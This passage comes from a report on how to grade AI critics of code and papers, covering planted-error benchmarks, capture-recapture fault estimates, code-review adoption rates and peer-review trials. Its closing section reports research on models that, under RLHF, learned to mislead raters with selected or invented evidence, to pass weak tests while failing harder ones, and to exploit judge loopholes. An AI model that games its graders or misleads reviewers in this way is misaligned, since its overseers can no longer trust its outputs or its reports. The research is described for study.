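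Callaham and colleagues also tried two measures that a journal could collect without asking editors for ratings: how often a reviewer recommended acceptance, and how often the recommendation matched the editor's decision. Both were poor predictors of how many flaws a reviewer found. The editors' ratings were imperfect but better than either measure.

A more direct test would compare individual critiques. A developer could collect pairs of critiques in which exactly one reports a planted error, and ask raters who don't know about the error which critique they prefer. If raters choose the critique that reports the error 50% of the time, their preferences don't indicate which critique reports it. About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from guessing. OpenAI's comparisons of CriticGPT don't test this, because the contractors could see a description of the inserted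 bug.

### Early tests of AI critics

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, planted errors in a paper at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024. Shah described the experiment in the NeurIPS session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). The paper had three versions, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution, and the conference's reviewers wrote 79 reviews of them. GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when prompted towards it, and never found the last. Usefully, each version can serve as a clean copy for the errors in the other two. But the experiment used only one underlying paper, and Shah warns that the results may not generalise.

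Liu and Shah tested GPT-4 on 13 short papers, each with one inserted error, and it found seven of the errors. They collected three answers to each of three prompts and counted an error as found if any of the nine answers caught it. By the same rule, GPT-4 raised a false alarm on two papers. A user who asked only once would have seen fewer errors caught and fewer false alarms. GPT-4 failed mainly on papers that stated a result without a full proof, where it needed outside knowledge to recognize that the result was wrong.

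In a pilot study, Liu and Shah also found that specific prompts, such as asking for errors, produced more useful answers than asking for a review. A critic's score on planted errors therefore depends on its instructions, and a grader should use the same instructions the critic will have in practice.

### 713 errors that were hard to find

Xi and colleagues, including Shah, automated the whole process. A language model read each paper, listed its main claims, and altered the text to undermine one claim at a time. It could change several passages to keep the paper consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each did this for 623 papers.

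The researchers then removed the easy errors. The model that had written each error judged whether it was too easy, and a fresh copy of the model tried to find the ones that remained. The researchers discarded any it found. Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote, only 632 remained. The researchers then discarded files that failed to compile and kept at most one error per paper from each model. This left 713 altered papers, 448 with an error by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 with one by GPT-5. Some of the original papers appear twice, once with an error from each model. Machine-learning researchers checked 118 of the errors and judged 110 valid.

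Each critic could list up to ten passages it considered wrong, in order of importance. It succeeded if any listed passage matched the planted error. The table shows results for five models from 2025.

| Critic | Found in its first 3 passages | Found in up to 10 passages | Average number of passages listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
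| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors that remained after the filters had removed most of the ones a model could find. This is not the share of all errors it can find. GPT-5 found more than half of the 1,358 GPT-5 errors that reached the last filter, and those are not in the test. A stricter filter would have lowered every score even if the critics stayed the same. The scores are useful for comparing these critics, but they can't be compared with the 25% to 33% that medical reviewers found. Newer models would also do better than these five.

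The number of passages counted affects the results almost as much as the choice of critic. GPT-5 found nearly twice as many planted errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro when each could list up to ten passages, but it also listed more than twice as many passages. When only the first three count, the gap shrinks to 3.5 percentage points. A wrong guess has no penalty beyond using up a place on the list, and the test includes no copies without planted errors. GPT-5's other passages may have contained genuine errors in the original papers or been false alarms. Xi and colleagues treat the number of passages as a measure of a human reviewer's workload, and recommend different critics depending on how much time the reviewer has.

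### Planted errors at AAAI-26

Biswas and colleagues also used planted errors to test AAAI-26's AI review system, which people liked for its thoroughness. They had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. Unlike the critics in *FLAWS*, the system wrote an ordinary review, and an AI judge decided whether the review identified the planted error. They compared the full system, which examines a paper in several stages, with a review from a single prompt. Two people also inspected 35 of the errors and decided whether a reviewer should report them.

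| Kind of error | Single prompt | Full system | Errors both people considered worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem and the main argument) | 35.3% | 67.3% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.6% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% | 22 of 35 |

The full system was clearly better on every kind of error, but the last column shows a problem with the overall score. The two people agreed that 9 of the 35 errors were too minor to mention, and disagreed about 4 more. If the sample is typical, between 26% and 37% of the planted errors are trivial, and a critic loses points for leaving them out. Suppose 30% are trivial. A careful critic that reports 80% of the serious errors and 10% of the trivial ones scores 59%, which ranks it below a critic that reports 65%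 of both kinds and scores 65%. The figures for correctness are more trustworthy, because nearly all of those errors were worth reporting.

A critic can also find an error and then leave it out of its review. The stage of the system that examined significance identified 53.2% of the planted significance errors, but only 44.8% appeared in the final review. Graders who see only the final text can't tell whether a critic missed an error or left it out.

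### How planted errors differ from natural ones

When a researcher makes an error without noticing it, they write the rest of the paper around it, so the paper is usually consistent with the error. A planted error is added to a paper written around the correct version. Traces of that version may remain, and a critic can then find the error by spotting an inconsistency. People also can only plant errors they can think of, so these tests leave out the kinds of error that nobody in the field has recognised yet.

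A critic trained on planted errors may learn what they look like, as CriticGPT probably did with inserted bugs. When a language model writes the errors, the critic may recognize them by the model's style. A grader can test for this by having the same model reword some correct passages without changing their meaning. If the critic objects to the reworded passages more often than to untouched ones, it is partly detecting the rewording.

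An AI critic may also have seen the original paper in training, or may find it on the web, and then it only has to notice what changed. Xi and colleagues chose papers that first appeared after January 2025 to make this less likely. A published set of planted errors becomes less useful as newer models train on it, so graders need to keep planting new errors.

### Estimating how many faults nobody found

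Planted errors show how many of the known faults a critic finds, but the work may also contain natural faults that nobody knows about. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch have marks. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of faults from the overlap between the faults that two critics find.

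Suppose one critic finds 12 real faults and another finds 10, with 4 in common. The second critic found 4 of the first critic's 12, which suggests that it finds about a third of all faults. If its 10 faults are a third of the total, there are about 30:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faults each critic found, and m is the number they share. The critics found 18 different faults between them, so about 12 of the estimated 30 remain unfound. With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 21 to 51. The estimate would also rise from 30 to 40 if the grader overlooked one match between the critics' faults.

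The formula assumes that finding a fault doesn't make one critic more likely to have found the same fault as the other. Critics that think alike violate this. Suppose the work really has 30 faults, but the two critics notice similar things and share 8 instead of 4. The estimate is then 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Since they found 14 different faults between them, it looks as though only one is left, when in fact there are 16. In general, the estimate is approximately:

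N × p₁p₂ / p₁₂

N is the true number of faults, p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each critic finds, and p₁₂ is the share that both find. If the critics are independent, p₁₂ equals p₁p₂ and the estimate of N is right on average, or nearly so, but if they tend to find the same faults, p₁₂ is larger and the estimate is too low. Kim and colleagues found far more overlap between two AI critics than between two people, so a pair of AI critics is a poor choice.

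If some faults are easier to find than others, even independent critics will overlap more than the formula assumes. In the first BMJ paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of nine major errors. If 60% of them caught the easiest error and the other eight were equally hard, two independent reviewers would have about 0.85 errors in common on average. The formula would then give about 7.8 errors instead of nine. The shortfall would be greater if the other eight also varied in difficulty. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither critic is able to find.

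False claims, by contrast, inflate the estimate. If 3 of the first critic's 12 faults and 2 of the second's 10 are false, and none of these are among the 4 that both critics reported, removing them lowers the estimate from 30 to 9 × 8 / 4, or 18. The grader therefore has to check the claims before using the formula.

Planted errors offer another way to estimate the total number of natural faults, using only one critic. If a critic finds 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 confirmed natural faults, its recall is about 60%, which suggests about 20 natural faults in total. This avoids the problem of critics that tend to find the same faults, but it works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. If they are easier, the critic's recall on natural faults is below 60% and the true total is above 20.

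## Comparing critiques with what happened later

Natural faults are often discovered later, when a program crashes, an author admits a mistake or a journal retracts a paper. Anyone who has kept the critiques can then check which critics mentioned the fault. But most outcomes depend on many things besides the critique. The table lists five kinds of outcome, starting with the most direct test of a critique.

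| Outcome | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails, or the author confirms a correction, for the reason the critic gave | The claim was true | Covers only faults that somebody can confirm |
| The author concedes the point and changes the work | The author agreed, or found it easier to comply than to argue | Authors also comply with false claims |
| The revised work is better | The critique as a whole was useful | Doesn't show which claims helped |
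| A replication fails, or a journal retracts the paper | The work probably had a serious problem | Can take years, and the critic may have raised a different problem |
| Other researchers cite the work | The work attracted attention | Has little to do with any single criticism |

Only the first kind can show that a particular claim was true. Much of the research on peer review uses citations instead, probably because they are easy to count.

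### Resolved comments and repaired faults

Code is the easiest kind of work to check, because a failing test can confirm a bug. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) describes c-CRAB, a benchmark that assesses AI reviews with tests made from human reviewers' comments. Such tests cover only the faults that people reported.

Few comments in everyday code review come with a test. Instead, developers mark comments as resolved, and companies report how often they do so. Alenezi gives an example of how this can mislead. A reviewer notices that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although it should accept only positive numbers. The programmer reformats the code, which makes the comment outdated but leaves the bug in place. The second version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third is correct, but a change to a helper function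 makes the fourth accept zero again. Someone who retested only the reviewer's example, −3, would have passed the last three versions, though only one of them is right.

Alenezi also simulated revision histories for 441 faults in small Python programs. A rule that treated a fault as resolved once the commented line changed was wrong for 72.9% of the versions that still contained the fault. Tests based only on the review comment, and rerun whenever relevant code changed, were wrong for 13% of those versions and caught 88.3% of the faults that came back. The histories are artificial, so the 72.9% is not an estimate of how often the rule would be wrong in real projects.

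### How often developers act on AI comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real projects. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Reviewers on GitHub can propose replacement code that the developer can accept directly. The researchers counted a proposal as adopted if a later change to the same line moved the code closer to the proposed version and that change survived in the final code.

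Their results and the company figures that Alenezi mentions look like the same kind of number, but they measure different things:

| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| AI comments that developers at Beko, an appliance maker, resolved | 73.8% |
| AI-started conversations about human-written code that led to a related change, in open-source projects | 24.5% |
| Code proposed by AI reviewers that developers adopted, in the same projects | 16.6% |
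| Reviewers' comments at Google that authors addressed by applying an AI-suggested edit | 7.5% |

The Google figure is about AI suggestions for responding to a reviewer's comment, not about AI critics. The gap between 73.8% and 16.6% isn't evidence that Beko had a better critic, because a developer can resolve a comment without changing anything.

Developers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers proposed, more than three times the rate for AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made 88,011 proposals and people made 25,673, so developers adopted about 14,600 proposals from AI and 14,500 from people. AI reviewers also made about 73,000 proposals that developers didn't adopt, so whether AI review is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a bad proposal. People proposed code in only 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI, and may have done so mainly when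 the fix was obvious.

Adoption rates can understate how often a critic is right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI proposals that developers had answered but not adopted. The most common reason (28.7%) was that the proposed code was incorrect or would break something. In 24.0% of cases the developer used a different fix, and in 11.2% someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no such change. In those last two groups, about 35% of the sample, the developer seems to have accepted the criticism but rejected the proposed code. Some of the proposals with incorrect or breaking code may also have pointed to real bugs.

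These reasons come only from proposals that somebody answered. At least 85% of AI-started conversations ended after the first comment, so the reason is unknown for most ignored proposals. Developers may have checked them and found them wrong, or never read them.

It is harder to find out whether the adopted proposals fixed real faults. Zhong and colleagues measured the code before and after each change, and found that AI proposals added slightly more lines than human ones (0.24 against 0.09 on average) and slightly increased complexity, while human ones slightly reduced it. A real bug fix can add a line or a condition, so this doesn't show that the AI changes were worse. The researchers note that their measures don't capture how prone code is to faults. A test that fails before the change and passes afterward would be better evidence.

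In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers who were asked about AI comments said they check whether the comments are valid. If a developer changes the code after such a check, that is some evidence that the comment was right, but the survey doesn't show how thorough the checks are.

### Authors who comply with false claims

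Authors may also act on a criticism they believe is wrong. Adding a harmless line of code can be quicker than arguing, and a scientist whose referee can block publication has a stronger reason to give in. How much this matters depends on how often authors act on false claims:

share of acted-on claims that are true = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the share of the critic's claims that are true, a is the chance that the author acts on a true claim, and b is the chance that the author acts on a false one. Suppose p is 80% and a is 90%. If the author feels free to refuse and b is only 10%, the author acts on 74% of all claims, and 97% of those are true. If the author is afraid of rejection and b is 60%, the author acts on 84% of all claims, but only 86% of those are true. The critic is equally accurate in both cases, so a higher action rate can be a sign of pressure on the author rather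 than accuracy.

Researchers who report only an action rate can't estimate b, so their readers can't tell which case applies.

One author at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, praised an AI critic for letting authors deal with issues that reviewers might raise. This is a hint that authors anticipate objections whether or not they agree with them.

### A randomised trial and a satisfaction survey

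That comment comes from a survey by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline. Of the 869 survey responses, 92.1% said they would use the tool again. Among respondents whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those whose papers included experiments, 31% said it had prompted new experiments.

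Specific changes like these are better evidence than satisfaction, but they are still self-reported. The survey received at most about one response for every five papers, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the gaps authors would have found on their own in the last days before the deadline. A new experiment may also have wasted the authors' time.

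*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized experiment at the ICLR 2025 conference. The researchers built an AI critic that commented on the conference's reviews, not on its papers. It mostly asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific. Of the 44,831 reviews, a randomly selected group was eligible for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and the papers' authors never saw it.

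Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. So about a third of the revisions would probably have happened without feedback, which a survey like ICML's can't measure.

An AI model then judged which of the critic's suggestions had made it into the revised reviews. It counted 12,222 of 18,322, or about two-thirds, but that covers only reviewers who revised. Out of all 69,836 suggestions, reviewers incorporated about 18%, so giving only the first rate makes the critic look much better. The two-thirds figure may also be slightly high. Slides from the NeurIPS session on AI in peer review describe a check in which people labelled 222 suggestions by hand and counted 59.5% as incorporated. The AI model's labels matched 92% of theirs.

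A reviewer can incorporate a suggestion without accepting its point. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The critic replied that the paper already reported results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead, which gave the author a new demand to meet.

Two AI researchers compared 100 original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these examples from reviewers who had incorporated more than 60% of their feedback, so the result doesn't apply to every review that received feedback. Revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average, and raters in the NeurIPS padding trial preferred longer reviews even when the extra words were useless. Here the extra words usually had some content, so length probably explains only part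 of the 89%.

The feedback had much smaller effects on later stages of the review process. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been eligible for feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on approximate group sizes, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 percentage points, so a small effect is possible. But acceptance is a poor test of this critic, because a clearer criticism can help an author answer it or help the committee see that the paper should be rejected.

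### Review scores and citations

Citation studies are an even less direct test of critiques. They check a reviewer's verdict on a whole paper, usually a score, rather than the truth of any single criticism. A reviewer can give a bad paper a low score for entirely mistaken reasons.

Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051, which is indistinguishable from zero. They could trace 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among those the correlation was 0.22. Citations had a correlation of 0.16 with reviewers' separate ratings of a paper's likely impact and 0.25 with reviewers' confidence in their own reviews.

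Kyle Siler and colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. A Chinese-language summary, Chengdu Institute of Biology's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), reports that manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations, but that the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers.

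Missing all 14 is less damning than it sounds, because the journals would have had about a one-in-three chance of doing so even if they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published. Editors also rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them to reviewers, so we can't learn anything about critiques from those 12.

A study of many more journals, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, compared rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. At 93% of the rejecting journals, the rejected papers did worse than the median paper in their new journal. On average they received 40.3% as many citations. Rejection thus seems to help predict later citations, even though journals reject some of the most successful papers. The delay in publication or other differences between the papers could explain some of the gap.

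### Why selection weakens the correlation

The correlation among accepted NeurIPS papers is near zero partly because these papers all had fairly good scores, and small differences between good scores are mostly noise. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot training. An entrance test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the course, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best test scores.

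A standard formula gives the approximate size of the effect:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among all the works, r′ is the correlation among the selected ones, and u is the spread of scores among the selected works divided by the spread among all of them. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its papers in 2014. If scores follow a bell curve and the highest-scoring papers were the ones accepted, u is about 0.49 for the accepted papers and 0.73 for the rejected ones.

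If the correlation among all submissions was 0.30, the formula predicts 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches the result, and 0.15 among accepted papers. The measured correlation among accepted papers is lower, at 0.051, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, so chance could just about explain the difference. The two NeurIPS figures are therefore compatible with reviewers having a modest ability to predict citations. The calculation is rough because real decisions don't follow scores exactly and nearly half of the rejected papers are missing.

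### Two readings of the same grant data

Research on grants shows how the same data can support opposite conclusions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, and lower numbers are better. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. After they controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's record, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. They concluded that reviewers add information that an applicant's record doesn't contain.

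*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picks one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

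The two results hardly conflict. The average grant in the larger dataset had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to well under 1% of the variation. A difference that small can matter to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it is almost useless for choosing between two good applications. Ratings of critiques are likewise more informative when averaged than when used individually.

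Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let a lottery choose among them. Their analysis also has the range problem, because they deliberately left out the applications with worse scores. It shows that reviewers can't rank good applications well, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise bad ones.

### Good critiques change the outcome

A correlation with later success can also be low because the critique worked. Lindner and Nakamura found that the NIH negotiates with applicants about problems that reviewers have raised. Projects with worse scores had their budgets and durations cut more before approval, and waited longer for it. The project that produces the papers therefore differs from the one that reviewers scored. Officials had also chosen about 15% of the funded applications ahead of others with better scores, presumably because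 they saw something promising in them. If those projects do well, that doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong about typical applications with such scores.

Comparing critiques with later outcomes can badly underrate a critic whose advice is followed. Suppose 100 papers each contain one serious error, and a critic finds 80 of the errors before publication. The authors fix all 80, and journals later retract 10 of the remaining 20 papers. None of the retracted papers will be ones the critic flagged. If the authors had ignored the same 80 objections, the critic would look far better, because journals would later retract some of those papers too.

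One advantage of retractions and failed replications over citations is that they may come with a reason. If a retraction notice gives a coding error as the reason, it can confirm that a critic who reported that error was right. But a failed replication may show only that a result doesn't hold up, not which of several criticisms was right. And a paper may not have been retracted only because nobody has checked it.

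Lindner and Nakamura point out that researchers often cite a paper because it supports an argument, and that exaggerated results tend to attract more citations than modest ones. If a critic persuades an author to tone down an exaggerated claim, the paper may become more accurate but less cited. Training a critic to predict citations could therefore teach it to recommend exaggerating claims.

### A design that avoids the main traps

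Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a fair test of grant reviews would have to fund projects at random across the whole range of scores and keep them unchanged. That would be expensive for grants, but something similar is feasible for critiques of code or draft papers:

1. Record every claim, with a date, before anyone knows the outcome. Each claim should be specific enough for a stranger to check.
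2. Have people who know the subject judge whether each claim is true before the author responds.
3. Assign works at random to receive a critique from critic A, a critique from critic B, or none.
4. Have other experts, who haven't seen the critiques, look for faults in the final versions.
5. Compare all the works in each group, including those whose authors ignored the critique.

Recording claims early is especially important for AI critics. A model that reviews a ten-year-old paper may have read about the paper's retraction in training, in which case its critique would not be a real prediction. The second step lets researchers measure compliance by counting how often authors acted on claims that experts had already judged false.

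The group without a critique shows how much authors improve their work unaided. Suppose 40% of the final versions in that group still contain a serious fault, compared with 30% in critic A's group. The study needs about 350 works in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Another version of the experiment randomises the claims within each critique, which requires fewer works because it makes the comparison within each work. If a critic makes ten claims about a program, the researchers send the author five at random and hold back the others until the revision is finished. A judge who doesn't know which five the author received then checks the final version for all ten faults. If 60% of the true faults disappear when the author has been told about them and 20% disappear when the author has not, researchers can attribute the difference of 40 percentage points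 to the critique. They need to allow for the fact that fixing one fault can remove another, and they should not hold back claims about dangerous security holes.

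## Combining the measures and training critics on them

Most people choosing between two critics can't wait for retractions or run a randomised trial, so they have to rely on quicker, easier measures. These can rank the critics differently, because raters may prefer the critic that makes more false claims. Averaging everything into one grade hides the difference. It is better to report the results of checking claims separately from raters' preferences, and to decide in advance how much each kind of mistake should count.

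### A grading protocol

1. State the use. Write down who will read the critiques, what they will do with them, and how many of the works they deal with are likely to be sound.
2. Fix the costs. Decide how bad it is to miss a serious fault, make a false claim or raise a nitpick, all in the same unit, such as minutes of the reader's time.
3. Draw the sample. Include works with planted errors, works with natural faults and clean works, and keep the groups separate in the results.
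4. Check the claims. Have people who know the subject judge every claim, or a random sample, without knowing which critic made it.
5. Collect preferences separately. Ask other raters which critique they prefer, without showing them the results of the checks.
6. Report both. Publish the number of claims of each type per work, the preference rate and the average length of the critiques.

Evaluators have to set the penalties for errors before they see the results, because afterwards they can often find penalties that make a favourite critic win. Different people need to check a critique's claims and rate how much they like it, because someone who has just rejected three of its claims will probably like it less.

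### An invented example

Suppose a developer grades two critics on documents that all contain serious faults. All the numbers are invented.

| Average per document | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, true claims | 2 | 1.4 |
| Nitpicks | 3 | 1.3 |
| False claims | 3 | 0.3 |
| All claims | 8 | 3 |

Raters prefer critic A. The developer gives 10 points for a serious, true claim, and subtracts 0.5 for a nitpick and c for a false claim:

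- Critic A: 2 × 10 − 3 × 0.5 − 3c = 18.5 − 3c
- Critic B: 1.4 × 10 − 1.3 × 0.5 − 0.3c = 13.35 − 0.3c

The scores are equal when c, the penalty for a false claim, is 5.15/2.7, or about 1.9 points. Critic A scores higher below that value and critic B above it. If a point equals ten minutes of work, critic B is better when a false claim wastes more than about 19 minutes.

The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for missed faults. Both critics reviewed the same documents, so subtracting 10 points for each serious fault missed, instead of adding 10 for each one found, would lower both scores by the same amount.

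The result depends heavily on how many documents are sound. Suppose half the documents in real use have no serious fault, and each critic makes as many nitpicks and false claims about these as about the faulty ones. Critic A then averages 8.5 − 3c and critic B averages 6.35 − 0.3c, so B scores higher once c exceeds about 0.8. A test that contains only faulty documents therefore favours critics that make many claims.

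The crossover point is also uncertain. If the developer checked 100 documents and the difference in serious faults found had a standard deviation of 1.2 per document, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 0.36 to 0.84. The crossover in the original example could then lie between about 1.0 and 2.8, even if the other averages were exact.

If c is 4, for example, the raters prefer critic A but critic B has the better score. To find out why, the developer can show the raters which claims were false and ask again. If they switch to critic B, they had probably overlooked the false claims. If they still prefer critic A, they may mind false claims less than the developer does, or they may like something the score doesn't measure, such as clear explanations.

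### Who should set the cost of a false claim

The people who have to deal with false claims are in the best position to estimate c. They know how long it takes to dismiss a false claim and what happens when nobody notices one, and a developer can time them at work. Raters who never act on a critique lose nothing when it is wrong. The critic's developer may know how much trouble false claims cause, but has an incentive to choose whichever value of c makes the critic look good.

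Different mistakes sometimes harm different people. A missed fault hurts the editor who publishes the flawed paper, while authors have to spend time refuting false claims. The editor would probably choose a lower c than the authors, and neither would be wrong. Publishing the crossover lets each of them see which critic is better for them.

The right value of c also depends on how the critic is used. OpenAI accepts more false alarms from a critic that only grades code during training than from one that comments on programmers' work. A developer who uses the same c for both will get a critic that is too cautious for the first job or raises too many false alarms for the second.

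### What changes when the grade becomes a training target

When raters compare finished critics, a small bias matters only if the critics differ in the feature the raters like. Training on the raters' grades reinforces such features. Suppose a grader gives half a point too much to any critique that cites an impressive but irrelevant technical standard. If 1 in 100 critiques does this, the average grade is only 0.005 points too high. But training makes those critiques more common, and once every critique cites such a standard, the average is half a point too high.

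Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its preference labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

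One way to optimise is to write n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method, the gold score followed the formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for this method is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d in the formula.

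Random error in the grades can't explain the fall in true quality. If a grade is true quality plus independent error, and both follow a bell curve, the grade's reliability is the share of any gain in grade that reflects better quality. A single NeurIPS rater's score had a reliability of about 0.34, so selecting critiques by such scores would deliver about a third of the apparent improvement, but true quality would still rise. For it to fall, the reward model has to overrate particular kinds of answer that become common only under strong optimisation.

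More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence, σ is how much answers vary in true quality, and p is the chance that an answer in the comparisons is relevant to a new task. If p is 0.1, the limit set by the data rises by only about half when the number of comparisons goes from 1,000 to a million. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by about 2.3. The experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, fit the predicted pattern closely.

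Both studies define true quality by the raters' own preferences. Aouad and colleagues allow for random mistakes in individual comparisons, but neither study covers mistakes that raters make consistently. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

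People also became worse at spotting wrong outputs. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, like those people write to check code. After training, its programs passed such tests but failed harder ones, and they were also less readable.

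The models are old and produced answers rather than critiques, but the same thing could happen with a critic trained on hurried raters' preferences. If raters can't check obscure claims, training can make those claims more common.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives developers a way to predict which weakness a model will exploit. They can multiply how often the model already produces each kind of bad answer by how often an AI judge accepts it. In all 12 of the paper's main training runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a bad answer that the judge accepts is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

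A developer could do the same calculation for a critic before training. Suppose 20% of its claims are vague and the judge accepts 30% of those, while 2% concern invented library bugs and the judge accepts 90% of those. The judge then wrongly accepts vague claims amounting to 6% of all claims and invented bugs amounting to 1.8%, so vagueness is the more urgent problem. The calculation doesn't predict what happens later in training. In several runs, a kind of answer that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the first one.

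Correcting a single bias may just replace one exploit with another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), training against an AI judge produced long, repetitive text, and adding a reward based on length led to other exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), an exploit can also spread beyond the training set if it is tied to a form of answer rather than to one particular answer. A critic that learns to be vague about code might therefore be vague about papers too.

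### Rewarding critiques that lead to better work

A developer can give a critique to a reviser, usually another model, and reward the critic if the revised work is better, instead of asking whether raters like the critique. Yu and colleagues sampled several critiques of each answer and several revisions per critique, then based each critique's reward on how its revisions compared with the original answer. Their critic did better on revisions than one trained on preferences between critiques.

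*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used revisions to filter the preferences in MultiCritique, a system for generating data to train critics. Four models critiqued each answer, and GPT-4 classified the flaws in the critiques' claims. Each flaw had a severity score from 1 to 5. Of two critiques, the one with the lower total severity was preferred, if the difference was large enough. Four small models then wrote eight revisions each from both critiques, and the researchers kept the pair only if the preferred critique led to better revisions on average.

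Reinforcement learning improved the critiques' scores only when the training pairs were filtered. GPT-4 scored the critiques 5.71 out of 10 before reinforcement learning, 6.07 after training on filtered pairs, and 4.84 after training on unfiltered ones. Without the filter, the score for revised answers still rose slightly, from 5.78 to 5.99, so someone who looked only at the revisions would have missed that the critiques had become worse.

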